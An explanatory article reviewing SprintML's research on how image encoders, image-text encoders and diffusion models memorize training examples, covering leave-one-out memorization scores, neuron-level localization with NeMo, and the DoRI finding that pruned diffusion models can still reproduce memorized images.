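# SprintML at CISPA on memorization in self-supervised and generative models

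## What does it mean for an image model to memorize a training example?

Developers train image models on very large collections of pictures so that the models learn general patterns, such as what swans look like or which words go with which scenes. Sometimes a model also memorizes a training example, meaning that it retains information specific to that example, beyond what it would have learned from the rest of the data. Memorization raises privacy questions, because developers often scrape training images from the internet without asking the people in them, and copyright questions, because an image generator can output a near copy of a protected picture.

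SprintML, a research group at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, has published on memorization since 2024. Franziska Boenisch and Adam Dziedzic founded the group in 2023 and lead it. According to *Our new Faculty* (Koltermann, 2023), the name stands for "Secure, Private, Robust, Interpretable, and Trustworthy Machine Learning". With outside collaborators, the group has studied memorization in image encoders (Wang, Kaleem and colleagues, 2024, *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*) and in encoders for images and text together (*Captured by Captions*, 2025). For image generators, *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) traced memorized pictures to a few neurons, but *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) later presented evidence against that account.

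### How encoders and diffusion models learn

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers called its representation. Self-supervised learning (SSL) trains the encoder without labels, on a task made from the images themselves. SimCLR, a contrastive method, uses augmentations, which are altered copies of an image, for instance cropped, flipped or recolored. It trains the encoder to make the representations of two augmentations of the same image more similar and those of different images less similar. A masked autoencoder (MAE) instead hides about 75 percent of an image and trains the encoder, together with a second network called a decoder, to fill in the missing patches. Wang and colleagues argue that all these methods still produce alignment, meaning that augmentations of the same image end up with similar representations. After training, developers typically use the encoder for a downstream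 task, for example by training a one-layer classifier on its representations.

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and, at each of many steps, removing part of the noise that a network predicts. To train the network, the program blends a clean image x with random noise ε into √a·x + √(1−a)·ε, and the network learns to predict ε. The number a ranges from 1 (the clean image) to 0 (pure noise), so the network trains on every degree of corruption.

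In a text-guided model such as Stable Diffusion, a text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, called a text embedding. The embedding enters the network at every denoising step through cross-attention layers, which connect regions of the image with parts of the prompt. The same prompt normally produces different images when the starting noise changes. Hintersdorf and colleagues observed that for a memorized prompt, the model generates the same training image regardless of the noise.

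### Influence, detection and reproduction

Both diffusion models and encoders can memorize training examples, but only a diffusion model can output a training photograph, because an encoder outputs only numbers. Researchers use "memorize" in three senses. The first is influence, which means that the trained model would have been measurably different without the example. The second is detection, which researchers test with membership inference. *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) defines this as an attack in which someone who holds one individual's data tries to determine, from a model or from published statistics, whether that individual was in the dataset. The third is reproduction, where the model outputs the example itself or a close copy.

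A record can influence a published result without being reproducible from it. *Bayesian Perspective on Memorization and Reconstruction* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Every record is a string of random bits. A program splits each record into pairs of neighboring bits and publishes a 1 for each pair whose bits differ and a 0 for each pair whose bits agree, so 1011 becomes 10. The records influence the release, and anyone who holds a candidate record can test whether it was used by computing its pairs and looking for a match. If records are long, one that wasn't used will almost never match by accident. But 10 fits 1011, 1000, 0111 and 0100 equally well, and each bit is still as likely to be 0 as 1. No attacker, whatever their computing power, can guess noticeably more than half the bits of a record. An attacker who already has a list of likely records could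 pick out the right ones, but their content would come from the list.

Experiments on trained models support the same conclusion, with less certainty. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, trained diffusion models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. Their membership inference attack flagged over 70 percent of the training images while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. But among about a million generated pictures, they found copies of only 1,280 images, or 2.5 percent of the dataset. A longer search might have found more, so this is a lower bound on what such models can reproduce. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports a similar gap between membership inference and extraction in text, including cases with a membership inference score of 0.97 and an extraction rate of zero.

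Inferring influence from reproduction looks safer than the reverse, but duplicates complicate it. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) treats extraction as proof of memorization, and memorization as proof that the text was in the training data. But if a dataset holds a hundred copies of a picture, removing one changes almost nothing, so that copy has hardly any influence even if the model readily reproduces the picture. Nasr and colleagues had the same problem with detection, because the CIFAR-10 images that best resisted membership inference were all duplicates. Comparing reproduction with influence only makes sense if one treats the copies as a single example.

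The choice of score also matters. In *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, Che, Xu and Yuan (2026) proved for language models that high influence, as researchers usually score it, and extractability do not imply each other. One of their constructions has high influence but resists extraction. Another outputs its training text in full after one reserved prompt, but no score based on the model's loss on that text detects this.

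A model can also reproduce all of a training image or only part of it. Kowalczuk and colleagues use the term verbatim memorization when a model reliably generates a training image with an almost pixel-perfect match, and template memorization when it closely replicates only parts of the image, such as the background or one object. The template category comes from Webster (2023). *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models* found that generators reproduced shop pictures of furniture intact except for the color of the carpet. The training data contained many versions of these pictures that differed only in that region. A plain pixel comparison misses such copies, so Webster first retrieved the nearest training image and then masked the part that varied.

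What counts as memorization depends partly on the purpose of the definition. Under the pixel-distance rule of Nasr and colleagues, a recognizable generated photograph of Barack Obama does not count as memorized, because no training image is close to it. They add that such pictures could still harm someone's privacy.

### The leave-one-out definition

Influence is the sense that carries over most easily to encoders, and it has a standard definition for labeled data, from Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*. Take a training set S that contains an image x with label y. Train models on S, and train others on S without x. The memorization score is

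mem(x) = Pr[a model trained on S predicts y for x] − Pr[a model trained on S without x predicts y for x]

The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training. An ordinary photograph of a cat gets the label "cat" whether or not the model trained on it, so it scores near 0. A photograph of a cat that someone mislabeled "truck" gets the label "truck" only from models that trained on it, so it scores near 1. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorized if its score is above some fixed value, such as 0.5.

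In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated that exact scores under this definition for 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. They instead trained between 2,000 and 4,000 models per dataset, each on a random 70 percent of the data. For each example, they then compared the models trained with it to those trained without it.

Differential privacy turns the same comparison into a guarantee. In its basic form, it requires that for any two datasets differing in one example, the probability of any training outcome differs by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. The usual training algorithm, DP-SGD, achieves this by limiting each example's effect on every model update and adding noise. Che and colleagues calculated the exact maximum influence the guarantee permits. Any score from 0 to 1 can differ by at most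 tanh(ε/2) on average between training with the example and training with another in its place. For ε = 1 this limit is 0.46, below the 0.5 threshold for counting a label as memorized. For ε = 8 it is 0.999, so the guarantee by itself rules out almost nothing.

### The Déjà Vu test

None of this transfers directly to SSL, where the model has no label to predict. Using the training loss instead does not help much. MAE computes its loss on the patches its decoder reconstructs, and SimCLR computes its loss on the output of an extra network on top of the encoder, so neither loss acts directly on the representations that downstream tasks use.

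Meehan, Bordes and colleagues, in *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* (2023), avoided the problem by using labels from a separate set of images. An encoder that learns to match different crops of a picture may also learn to associate a patch of background with the object in front of it. In their example, a photograph of a black swan is cropped so that only water remains. An encoder can learn from many pictures that water goes with waterbirds, which they call correlation. They call it memorization if the patch of water leads specifically to a black swan, and would not with an encoder trained on similar data without that photograph.

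To measure this, they split ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, into three non-overlapping sets. They train one encoder, the target model, on the target set and another, the reference model, on the reference set, and keep the remaining images as a labeled public set. For each image in the target set, the test takes the largest crop that avoids the labeled object, computes the crop's representation, and finds the public images with the nearest representations. The most common class among these neighbors is the guess for the missing object. Repeating the procedure with the reference model shows how often the object can be guessed just from its correlation with the rest of the image, and the target model's additional accuracy measures memorization. With VICReg, another SSL method, on the 1 percent of images whose neighbors agreed most, the target model's guesses were right nearly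 95 percent of the time, far more often than the reference model's.

Wang and colleagues object that the Déjà Vu test needs labeled public data from the same distribution as the training data, although SSL is meant to work without labels. The test also relies on cropping, which not every SSL method uses, and on each picture having a single class, which does not suit tasks such as estimating depth. An appendix to *Do SSL Models Have Déjà Vu?* replaces the background crop with the lower left corner of the image, so that nobody has to draw boxes around objects. This variant slightly underestimates memorization and still needs class labels, so it does not resolve the main objection. One advantage of the Déjà Vu test over SprintML's replacement is that a positive result identifies a concrete fact, the object in the picture, that somebody could infer from the model.

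### SSLMem

SprintML's measure, SSLMem, keeps the leave-one-out comparison and replaces the label with alignment. Let f be an encoder trained on a dataset that includes image x, and g a reference model trained without x. Draw two random augmentations of the image, x′ and x″, and let d be the distance between their representations. Then

m(x) = average of d(g(x′), g(x″)) − average of d(f(x′), f(x″))

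The averages are over many augmentations and, in principle, many training runs of each encoder. A positive score means that training on x brought the representations of its augmentations closer together than training on the rest of the data alone would have.

A hypothetical example shows why the score subtracts the distance under f from the distance under g. Suppose an odd image, a car with a tree growing through its roof, has an average distance of 0.8 under g and 0.3 under f, so it scores 0.5. An easy image, a plain white car from the side, has 0.32 under g and 0.30 under f, so it scores 0.02. Both images are equally well aligned under f, but g aligns the white car almost as well because it learned from the other cars in the dataset. Only the odd car's alignment depends on its own presence in the training set. A poorly aligned image can also be memorized. If an image's distance fell from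 1.2 under g to 0.8 under f, it would score 0.4 even though its augmentations would remain far apart.

Retraining encoders for every image is impractical because SSL runs are long and the models are large. Wang and colleagues therefore train just two encoders and test thousands of images at once. For CIFAR10, both encoders share 40,000 training images. Encoder f also trains on 5,000 candidates, the images whose memorization the researchers want to measure, and encoder g trains on a different 5,000. They first considered withholding the candidates from g without replacing them, but an encoder trained on a tenth less data had worse alignment in general, which would have inflated every score. They average over five random augmentations per image, repeat the experiment with three random seeds, and divide the differences by their overall range so that scores fall between −1 and 1.

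The shortcut departs from the definition by changing 5,000 images at once, so a candidate's score also reflects the absence of similar candidates from g's training data. As a partial check, Wang and colleagues raised the overlap between the two training sets from 80 to 85 percent, and the average score barely changed (0.339 against 0.337). However, in one experiment with an MAE encoder, candidates averaged about 0.31 and shared images almost exactly 0, as they should, but test images that were in neither training set averaged 0.10, although by symmetry they should also average 0. A score of 0.1 for an individual candidate is therefore weak evidence that the encoder memorized it.

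## Which examples do encoders memorize, where, and does it help them?

The images that score highest on SSLMem are mostly unusual. In Wang and colleagues' examples, standard-looking digits, cars and ships score low and odd-looking ones score high. They explain that augmentations of ordinary images overlap. For example, a crop of one car's wheel looks much like a crop of another's. An unusual image has few crops that resemble those of other images, so an encoder can learn little about it from those other images.

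SSL methods agree only loosely on which images they memorize most. Wang and colleagues ranked the 5,000 candidates by memorization score for each encoder and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was between 0.21 and 0.26 for pairs of SSL encoders, and between 0.07 and 0.11 for an SSL encoder and a network trained with labels. So what a network memorizes depends on the training task as well as on the image.

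### Removing the most memorized images

If memorization were only a side effect of training, removing the most memorized images should cost an encoder no more than removing others. To test this, Wang and colleagues trained MAE encoders on two separate halves of CIFAR10, measured memorization, and removed between 500 and 16,000 of the most memorized images from one half. Accuracy fell further than after removing the same number at random, both on CIFAR10 and on two other image sets. They then repeated the experiment with a larger encoder and ImageNet pictures:

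| Downstream task | All images | 20,000 random images removed | 20,000 most memorized images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification (accuracy) | 68.2% | 62.9% | 58.9% |
| Food-101 classification (accuracy) | 59.0% | 53.1% | 50.1% |
| Flower102 classification (accuracy) | 60.1% | 55.3% | 51.5% |
| Segmentation (mIoU, higher is better) | 45.4 | 44.4 | 43.8 |
| Depth estimation (error, lower is better) | 0.289 | 0.302 | 0.311 |

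In classification, the gap between random and targeted removal is three to four points, with standard deviations of about one point. The result is much weaker for segmentation, which means labeling every pixel with the object it belongs to. The gap there is only 0.6 points in mIoU, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap with the true ones, up to 100. Wang and colleagues give no error bars for this gap, so it could be chance. The same is true for depth. For both tasks, they also retrained the whole encoder on new labeled data, which may have made up for some of the missing images.

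Wang and colleagues conclude that memorization is "required for downstream generalization", meaning good performance on new images. Feldman had argued this theoretically for labeled data. Natural data contains many rare kinds of object, and if a kind appears only once in the training set, a model must retain what that example showed to recognize the kind later.

However, the removal experiment doesn't separate the effect of memorization from the effect of losing information. Removing the only photograph of a rare bird takes away what the encoder memorized about that photograph, but also anything general it could have learned about such birds, and accuracy could fall for either reason. A cleaner test would keep the photograph in the training set and only prevent the encoder from retaining details specific to it.

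Differential privacy comes closest to such a test. At ε = 20, the average SSLMem score of an MAE encoder on CIFAR10 fell from 0.307 to 0.182, and accuracy fell from 69.4 to 54.2 percent. At ε = 8, the score was 0.107 and accuracy was 33.7 percent. Images in neither training set averaged about the same score (0.10) in the ordinary MAE experiment, so little measurable memorization may have remained at ε = 8.

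Wang and colleagues take the 36-point loss of accuracy under private training as another sign that SSL needs memorization. But the limits and noise of private training apply to every image, so they also disrupt the learning of ordinary patterns. Because CIFAR10 is small, the researchers also had to use smaller batches than the method's defaults, which made the noise larger relative to what the images contribute. The loss is hard to attribute to memorization alone, since removing 20,000 of the most memorized ImageNet pictures lowered accuracy by only nine points.

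Another of their experiments has a similar problem. They added a penalty to the training loss for placing augmentations of the same image close together, and both memorization and accuracy fell. But this closeness is a large part of what makes SSL representations useful, so the penalty could lower accuracy even if memorization had no effect on it.

SprintML's own training curves suggest that some memorization is unnecessary. On CIFAR10, accuracy leveled off after a few hundred passes through the data while memorization kept rising, so at least the later memorization brought no visible benefit. Overall, the experiments show that unusual images are valuable training data, but not that an encoder has to memorize them individually to benefit from them.

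The training sets were also small (50,000 images in most experiments and 100,000 for ImageNet), with hundreds of passes through each. Applying SSLMem to a large public encoder would require training a second encoder of the same kind, which few groups can afford. In *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently* (2025), Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues at Meta removed this requirement from the Déjà Vu test by replacing the reference model with simpler estimates of how well the rest of a picture predicts the object in it. They found that open-source models typically memorize less overall than similar models trained on a subset of the data. Their test measures something different from SSLMem, but the result suggests that SprintML's averages would be too high for large public encoders.

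### Memorization by layer

SSLMem gives one score for a whole encoder's treatment of an image. To find where in the network memorization arises, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, applied the same comparison to the output of each layer. They first rescale the score, with D_f and D_g standing for its two average distances, under encoder f and reference model g:

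m′(x) = (D_g − D_f) / (D_g + D_f)

The car with a tree through its roof has distances of 0.8 and 0.3, so its m′ is 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. A layer's LayerMem is the average m′ over a set of training images, computed from that layer's output instead of the final representation. Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a late layer's score includes memorization from earlier layers. The researchers therefore also report ΔLayerMem, a layer's LayerMem minus that of the previous layer.

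In ResNet9, a small convolutional network trained with SimCLR on CIFAR10, LayerMem rose from 0.091 in the first layer to 0.308 in the eighth, while ΔLayerMem stayed between 0.027 and 0.034 and was highest in the sixth layer. Memorization thus grows with depth mainly because every layer adds a similar amount. The layers also differ in which images they memorize most. The seventh and eighth layers shared 94 of their 100 most memorized images, but the first and eighth shared only 16.

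The researchers also tested vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches. Attention layers exchange information between patches, and fully connected layers then process each patch separately. In the last block of a small vision transformer, the attention layer added about 0.01 to LayerMem and the fully connected layer about 0.02. The fully connected layers added more in the other blocks too. This matches earlier findings on language models. Size may be part of the reason, since the fully connected layers of a standard transformer block hold about twice as many weights as its attention layer. But size can't fully explain differences between layers in general, since the seventh and eighth layers of ResNet9 each have twice as many weights as the sixth but added less.

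### Memorization by unit

UnitMem looks at single units, meaning one neuron in a fully connected layer or one channel in a convolutional layer. For each training image, Wang and colleagues average the unit's activation over ten augmentations. They then take the image with the highest average, μ_max, and compare it with the mean over all other images, μ_rest:

UnitMem = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

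If one image activates a unit at 0.9 and the others average 0.1, the score is 0.8/1.0 = 0.8. If the others average 0.6, the score is 0.3/1.5 = 0.2. A score near 1 means that the unit responds almost only to one image.

Units with high UnitMem scores occur in every layer, including the first, and tend to respond to the images that SSLMem ranks highest. In ResNet9, UnitMem averaged about 0.51 in the first layer and 0.52 in the last for the 50 most memorized images, compared with roughly 0.24 and 0.25 for the 50 least memorized. Differentially private training at ε = 8 lowered the average, but some units still scored high.

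UnitMem uses no reference model, so it takes little compute but is a weaker measure of memorization. An unusual picture might activate a unit strongly even in an encoder that never trained on it. As a check, the researchers trained one layer further on a single test image. The score of the highest-scoring unit rose from 0.754 to 0.826, and that of an inactive unit rose from 0 to 0.011, while other units didn't change. UnitMem therefore responds when a unit learns one image, but this check doesn't show how many high scores in an ordinary encoder arise that way.

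In a second check, the researchers pruned units from ResNet9 and measured accuracy on CIFAR10. Accuracy fell from 70.4 percent to 53.0 percent when they pruned the 10 percent of units with the highest UnitMem in each layer, to 58.1 percent when they pruned random units, and to 62.6 percent when they pruned the lowest-scoring units. The high-scoring units therefore matter for accuracy. However, the researchers count this as confirmation of UnitMem because they assume that generalization requires memorization, which is the claim in dispute. They didn't test whether the pruned encoder had lost what it memorized about particular images. Units that never activate also score 0, and pruning them doesn't lower accuracy, which may partly explain why pruning low-scoring units hurt accuracy least.

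The comparison with supervised networks also uses ClassMem, which measures how much more strongly a unit responds to the class that activates it most than to the other classes. In an SSL encoder trained on CIFAR100, a set of small images in 100 classes, most units in every layer scored higher on UnitMem than on ClassMem. In a network of the same design trained with labels, units in early layers were slightly more sensitive to individual images than to classes, but most units in later layers responded to classes.

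UnitMem alone can't show this difference. Suppose a unit responds at 0.9 to all 100 pictures of one class and at 0 to the other 9,900. Its UnitMem is 0.98, although it treats all pictures in the class alike. To rule out class selectivity as the explanation for high scores in SSL encoders, the researchers computed UnitMem on pictures of cars only, where a unit that detects cars or wheels should score low. Some units still scored high. *Captured by Captions* later used UnitMem without ClassMem, and describes the later neurons of supervised networks as memorizing individual examples. This contradicts the earlier study, and class-selective units are a likely reason for the discrepancy.

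### Image-text encoders and wrong captions

CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Training brings the representations of an image and its caption close together and pushes mismatched images and captions apart. *Captured by Captions* adapts the leave-one-out comparison to such pairs with a measure called CLIPMem. It first computes an alignment score A for a model, which is the similarity between the image and its caption, minus the average similarity between the image and unrelated captions, minus the average similarity between the caption and unrelated images. Then

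CLIPMem = A(model trained with the pair) − A(model trained without it)

The researchers trained CLIP on 70,000 images from COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions. To test the effect of wrong captions, they shuffled the captions of 500 of the 5,000 candidate pairs. The mis-captioned pairs had an average memorization score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the other candidates and 0.438 in a model trained without the shuffling. The highest-scoring pairs in the ordinary data also had poor captions, including "I am unable to see an image above". This makes sense, because a model can't predict from other pairs which photograph such a caption belongs to. Vague captions also scored highest in a model trained once on each of seven million pairs from the photo site Flickr, so the effect doesn't require repeated training on the same pairs.

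Wrong captions also affect whether memorization helps. On COCO, removing up to 100 of the most memorized pairs raised ImageNet accuracy well above the level reached by removing random pairs. Targeted removal became worse than random removal somewhere between 400 and 800 pairs. With 75,000 pairs from CC3M, a collection of web images, this happened between 1,600 and 3,200 removed pairs. The researchers suggest that the most memorized pairs mostly have wrong captions, which harm the model, and that removing more pairs takes out rare but correct ones, which help it.

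In a supporting control experiment, the researchers gave 200 CIFAR10 images wrong labels and trained a supervised network. Accuracy peaked after they removed about 200 of the most memorized images, and removing the most memorized images became worse than removing random ones only at roughly 3,200 images. A high memorization score can therefore indicate either a mislabeled example or a rare but useful one, so removing highly memorized examples can help or hurt accuracy.

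Memorization also fell without any removal. Training with five captions per image instead of one lowered the average CLIPMem from 0.438 to 0.423 and raised ImageNet accuracy from 63.1 to 64.9 percent. Adding moderate random noise to the text representations gave a CLIPMem of 0.417 and an accuracy of 65.3 percent. With much stronger noise, CLIPMem rose to 0.504 and accuracy fell to 51.9 percent. The improvements are modest, with standard deviations of nearly one point in accuracy, but they suggest that reducing memorization doesn't always make an encoder worse.

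The evidence that the text encoder memorizes more than the image encoder is weaker. *Captured by Captions* reports average SSLMem scores of 0.209 for the text encoder and 0.168 for the image encoder, but later gives 0.209 as the image encoder's score. Even if the first pair of numbers is right, the test used crops for images and five different human captions for text, which may not be comparable alterations. Varying the images during training lowered CLIPMem to 0.424, almost the same as the 0.423 reached by varying the captions, although the researchers had first removed 6,000 mis-captioned examples from the version with varied images.

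Independent work has found evidence of memorization in CLIP at a larger scale. *Déjà Vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models* (Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri, 2024) adapted the Déjà Vu test to image-caption pairs and found that models retain information about individual objects in training images, beyond what correlations or the caption could explain. One of the tested models had trained on 40 million stock photos from Shutterstock. The test doesn't show whether wrong captions dominate memorization at that scale too.

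### Audio, video and mismatched content

*MultiMem* (Wang, Boenisch and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to encoders for three or four modalities (types of data such as text, images, audio and video). For each example, it adds up the similarities between all the modalities and subtracts the similarities with unrelated examples. It then computes the memorization score using the same leave-one-out comparison as CLIPMem.

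In these multimodal models, the most memorized examples are those whose modalities don't match. One video shows only a dark screen, while its caption describes a man talking about fluid pressure. It had the highest memorization score in a model for video and text, but ranked 36th in a model that also used the audio, where the man can be heard talking about fluid pressure. In the model with audio, a cartoon whose caption matched neither the picture nor the dialogue had the second-highest score.

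Wang and colleagues reduced memorization in AudioCLIP, an encoder for audio, images and text. Late in training, they selected the 5 percent of examples with the highest memorization scores and added noise to those examples' representations from then on. The average score fell by about 20 percent, from 0.332 to 0.262. Retrieval, measured as how often the right text was among the model's top five matches for a sound and image, improved from 36.9 to 43.3 percent. Accuracy at classifying sounds rose from 76.7 to 80.8 percent. Removing the most memorized examples after training and then training a little longer helped less, with a score of 0.282 and retrieval of 39.3 percent.

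Noise can improve a network simply by making it less sensitive to small changes, so the researchers also added it to other examples. Retrieval barely changed with randomly chosen examples (37.2 percent) and fell slightly with the least memorized ones. Choosing the examples with the highest training loss gave 39.9 percent. The choice of examples matters, and selecting by training loss identifies some of the right ones. But the researchers report each retrieval result from a single run, and AudioCLIP's training set held fewer than 9,000 recordings, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

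Whether such methods reduce memorization also depends on the measure. When Wang and colleagues added noise to all three modalities throughout training, the joint score fell from 0.332 to 0.264 and retrieval improved to 43.1 percent. But SSLMem, measured on each encoder separately, rose from 0.188 to 0.236 for audio, 0.191 to 0.262 for images and 0.210 to 0.269 for text. The model memorized fewer links between mismatched sounds, pictures and words, but each encoder memorized more about its own inputs. A developer who wants the image encoder to memorize less about individual pictures would therefore have to test that encoder separately.

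## Are memorized images held in a few neurons of a diffusion model?

UnitMem measurements showed memorizing units in every layer of an image encoder. Hintersdorf and colleagues concluded in 2024 that a handful of neurons, and sometimes a single one, are responsible for a diffusion model's memorization of a given picture. SprintML's two leaders did this work with researchers at TU Darmstadt and the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). In 2026 the same five researchers and Antoni Kowalczuk published evidence that switching off those neurons hides the pictures without removing them from the model.

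### How NeMo selects neurons

The 2024 method, NeMo, searches the cross-attention layers because the prompt reaches Stable Diffusion's denoising network only through them. In each layer, "keys" help determine which parts of the prompt a region of the image draws on, and "values" carry the content that the region receives. Blocking the value layers in the first half and the middle of the network affected memorization most, so NeMo searches only those.

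To check quickly whether a prompt still triggers a memorized image, NeMo runs only the first denoising step and subtracts the starting noise from the network's predicted noise. It does this for ten random seeds and compares the results in pairs with SSIM, a standard measure of image similarity. The highest pairwise similarity is the memorization score. A prompt counts as memorized if it scores above 0.428, which is one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary prompts.

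*How Diffusion Models Memorize* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025) helps explain why the first step reveals so much. It proves under idealized assumptions that if the training error on a picture and its caption is low enough, the network can predict that picture from pure noise. If the network predicts the training image x for any starting noise z, the predicted noise is (z − √a·x)/√(1−a). Since a is close to 0 at this step, subtracting z leaves roughly −√a·x, a faint negative of the training image that is the same for every seed.

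To find the neurons behind a high score, NeMo compares each neuron's activation on the memorized prompt with its usual activation on ordinary prompts. It switches off neurons that differ by more than five standard deviations, then lowers this cutoff and adds the most active neurons of each layer until the score drops below the threshold. Many of these candidates are irrelevant, so NeMo switches them back on, first layer by layer and then one by one, and discards those for which the score stays below the threshold.

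Hintersdorf and colleagues tested NeMo on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 500 memorized prompts. NeMo narrowed the median number of neurons from 26.5 candidates to 4 for verbatim cases, and from 674.5 to 21 for template cases. For each of 28 verbatim prompts, it found just one neuron. They measured copying with SSCD, a network that compares images and gives near-identical ones a score close to 1. For verbatim cases, turning off the selected neurons reduced similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, while turning off the same number of random neurons reduced it only to 0.80. Image quality on ordinary prompts hardly changed even with 750 neurons off.

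However, it is hard to tell from NeMo's counts how many neurons store a picture. If two neurons both carry information about it but silencing one is enough to lower the score, NeMo drops the other. The counts therefore show how few neurons one has to silence to stop a prompt from reproducing its picture. Some of the neurons also respond to more than one picture. Two, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17 percent of the verbatim prompts.

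Hintersdorf and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. They wrote that the neurons trigger replication and that other parts of the network, such as convolutional and fully connected layers, carry it out. But they described NeMo as a way to permanently mitigate memorization in published models, which would be true only if no other input could trigger the same picture.

### Bringing "removed" images back

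Kowalczuk and colleagues tested whether memorized images are held in a few neurons. Their test, DoRI, leaves the pruned model's weights unchanged and searches for an altered text embedding that makes the model generate a known training image. The search requires the image itself and full access to the model. Because it adjusts the embedding's numbers rather than the words of a prompt, the result needn't correspond to any sentence.

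They applied DoRI to NeMo and to another pruning method, Wanda, which Chavhan and colleagues had adapted from language models. Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the activations it receives, and removes the 1 percent of weights that score highest on memorized prompts. It prunes fully connected layers, not cross-attention layers. The table gives the memorization rate, the share of verbatim-memorized images that the model still reproduces (SSCD above 0.7) in at least one of ten generations. The last row shows a method Kowalczuk and colleagues propose instead of pruning.

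| Method | v1.4, original prompt | v1.4, altered embedding | v2.0, original prompt | v2.0, altered embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Wanda | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

One objection is that a long enough search might make the model output any image, memorized or not, and Kowalczuk and colleagues found that it can. A text embedding contains 59,136 numbers, while the compressed image that Stable Diffusion generates has only 16,384. After 1,000 search steps, the model reproduced all 100 of the ordinary photographs they tried.

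They therefore limited the search to 50 steps. The memorization rate for non-memorized images was then 0.00 in the main experiment and 0.02 in a repetition. The rate rose to 0.25 after 150 steps, and reliable reproduction took about 500. After pruning with NeMo, a single step was enough to reproduce 73 percent of the memorized images. Pruning with Wanda raised the number of steps needed, with a rate of 0.18 after 10 steps and 0.49 after 25. The difference between memorized and other images grew when the researchers kept the embeddings no larger than those of real prompts. Under the tightest size limit, memorized images could still be reproduced within 50 steps, but other images took 10,000.

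The control makes it very likely that the pruned models retained information about the training images, but it doesn't show that a user could retrieve those images by typing a prompt. When the researchers searched for such prompts with an existing method, they recovered no memorized images from the pruned models.

### Stored across the network, or reachable by many routes?

Kowalczuk and colleagues further conclude that memorization isn't local at all. They give three arguments, based on the text embeddings, the activations and the weights.

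For the first, they took a single memorized image and searched for text embeddings that trigger it, starting from 100 random points. All 100 searches succeeded, and the resulting embeddings stayed close to their scattered starting points. This refutes the idea that only inputs near the original caption trigger the image. But it doesn't show where in the network the image is stored, because many different inputs could trigger an image stored in one place, just as a computer program could display the same file for any of a hundred passwords.

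They then compared the activations that these 100 embeddings produce in the first denoising step. The activations differed about as much as those for prompts of 100 different memorized images. In the layers that NeMo examines, this almost follows from the first argument, because a value layer multiplies the text embedding by a matrix, so very different embeddings will usually give very different values. The similar results in other parts of the network are better evidence, but they also cover only the first step, and the activations could become more similar in later steps.

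The third argument is that NeMo and Wanda select different weights depending on which embedding triggers the image. For Wanda, the overlap between two selections (the number of weights in both, divided by the number in either) was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others. These higher figures are partly an artifact, because NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers and the researchers counted that as perfect agreement. Selections for the same image overlapped no more than selections for different images, so neither method isolates weights specific to an image. But both methods choose weights by their activations, so this argument largely repeats the second.

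Stronger pruning provides more direct evidence. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo five times in a row, each time pruning the neurons behind the newly found embeddings, and DoRI still recovered 99 percent of the images. Pruning 10 percent of the weights with Wanda cut DoRI's recovery rate to 1 percent, but it also raised FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, from 14.44 to 37.34. So in the layers that these methods target, nobody has found a small set of weights that can be removed to erase the memorized images without damaging the rest of the model.

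This rules out the simple version of the 2024 claim, that an image is stored in a few cross-attention neurons. The image could still be spread over the whole network or concentrated somewhere that neither method searches. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that self-attention or convolutional layers could show signs of localized memorization. They note that switching off convolutional neurons didn't reduce memorization in the NeMo study, but that experiment used only the original prompts, so it couldn't detect what other inputs would bring back.

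### Fine-tuning the whole model

If removing a small set of weights can't erase a memorized image, the alternative is to retrain all the weights. Kowalczuk and colleagues first run the memorized prompts through a model pruned with NeMo to generate substitute images, which have similar content but different details. They then repeatedly search for embeddings that trigger the memorized image and train the model to respond to them with the substitutes. They also include ordinary captioned pictures in training, which preserves the model's general abilities.

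After five passes over the memorized images, the memorization rate under DoRI was 0.02, with one heavily duplicated picture remaining. FID improved from 14.44 to 13.61, possibly because of the extra training on ordinary pictures. In Stable Diffusion v2.0, the rate fell to 0.06 and FID worsened slightly, from 15.21 to 16.01.

SISS, the best existing method for making a model forget individual images, also fine-tunes the whole model, but it left a rate of 0.39. The comparison is somewhat unfavorable to SISS because the researchers couldn't construct the required training sets for 9 of the 112 verbatim images, so those images stayed in the model. Still, its result shows that changing every weight isn't enough. The substitutes and the variety of triggers probably also matter.

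The low rate for adversarial fine-tuning also depends on the 50-step limit. When the researchers allowed 100 steps from random starting points, the fine-tuned v1.4 model reproduced 29 percent of the memorized images. The original model reproduced 8 percent of non-memorized images after 100 steps, though from a different starting point, so some trace of the memorized images probably survived fine-tuning. Training against longer searches lowered the 29 percent to 5 percent, so the remedy can be made stronger with more computation.

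### Partial copies

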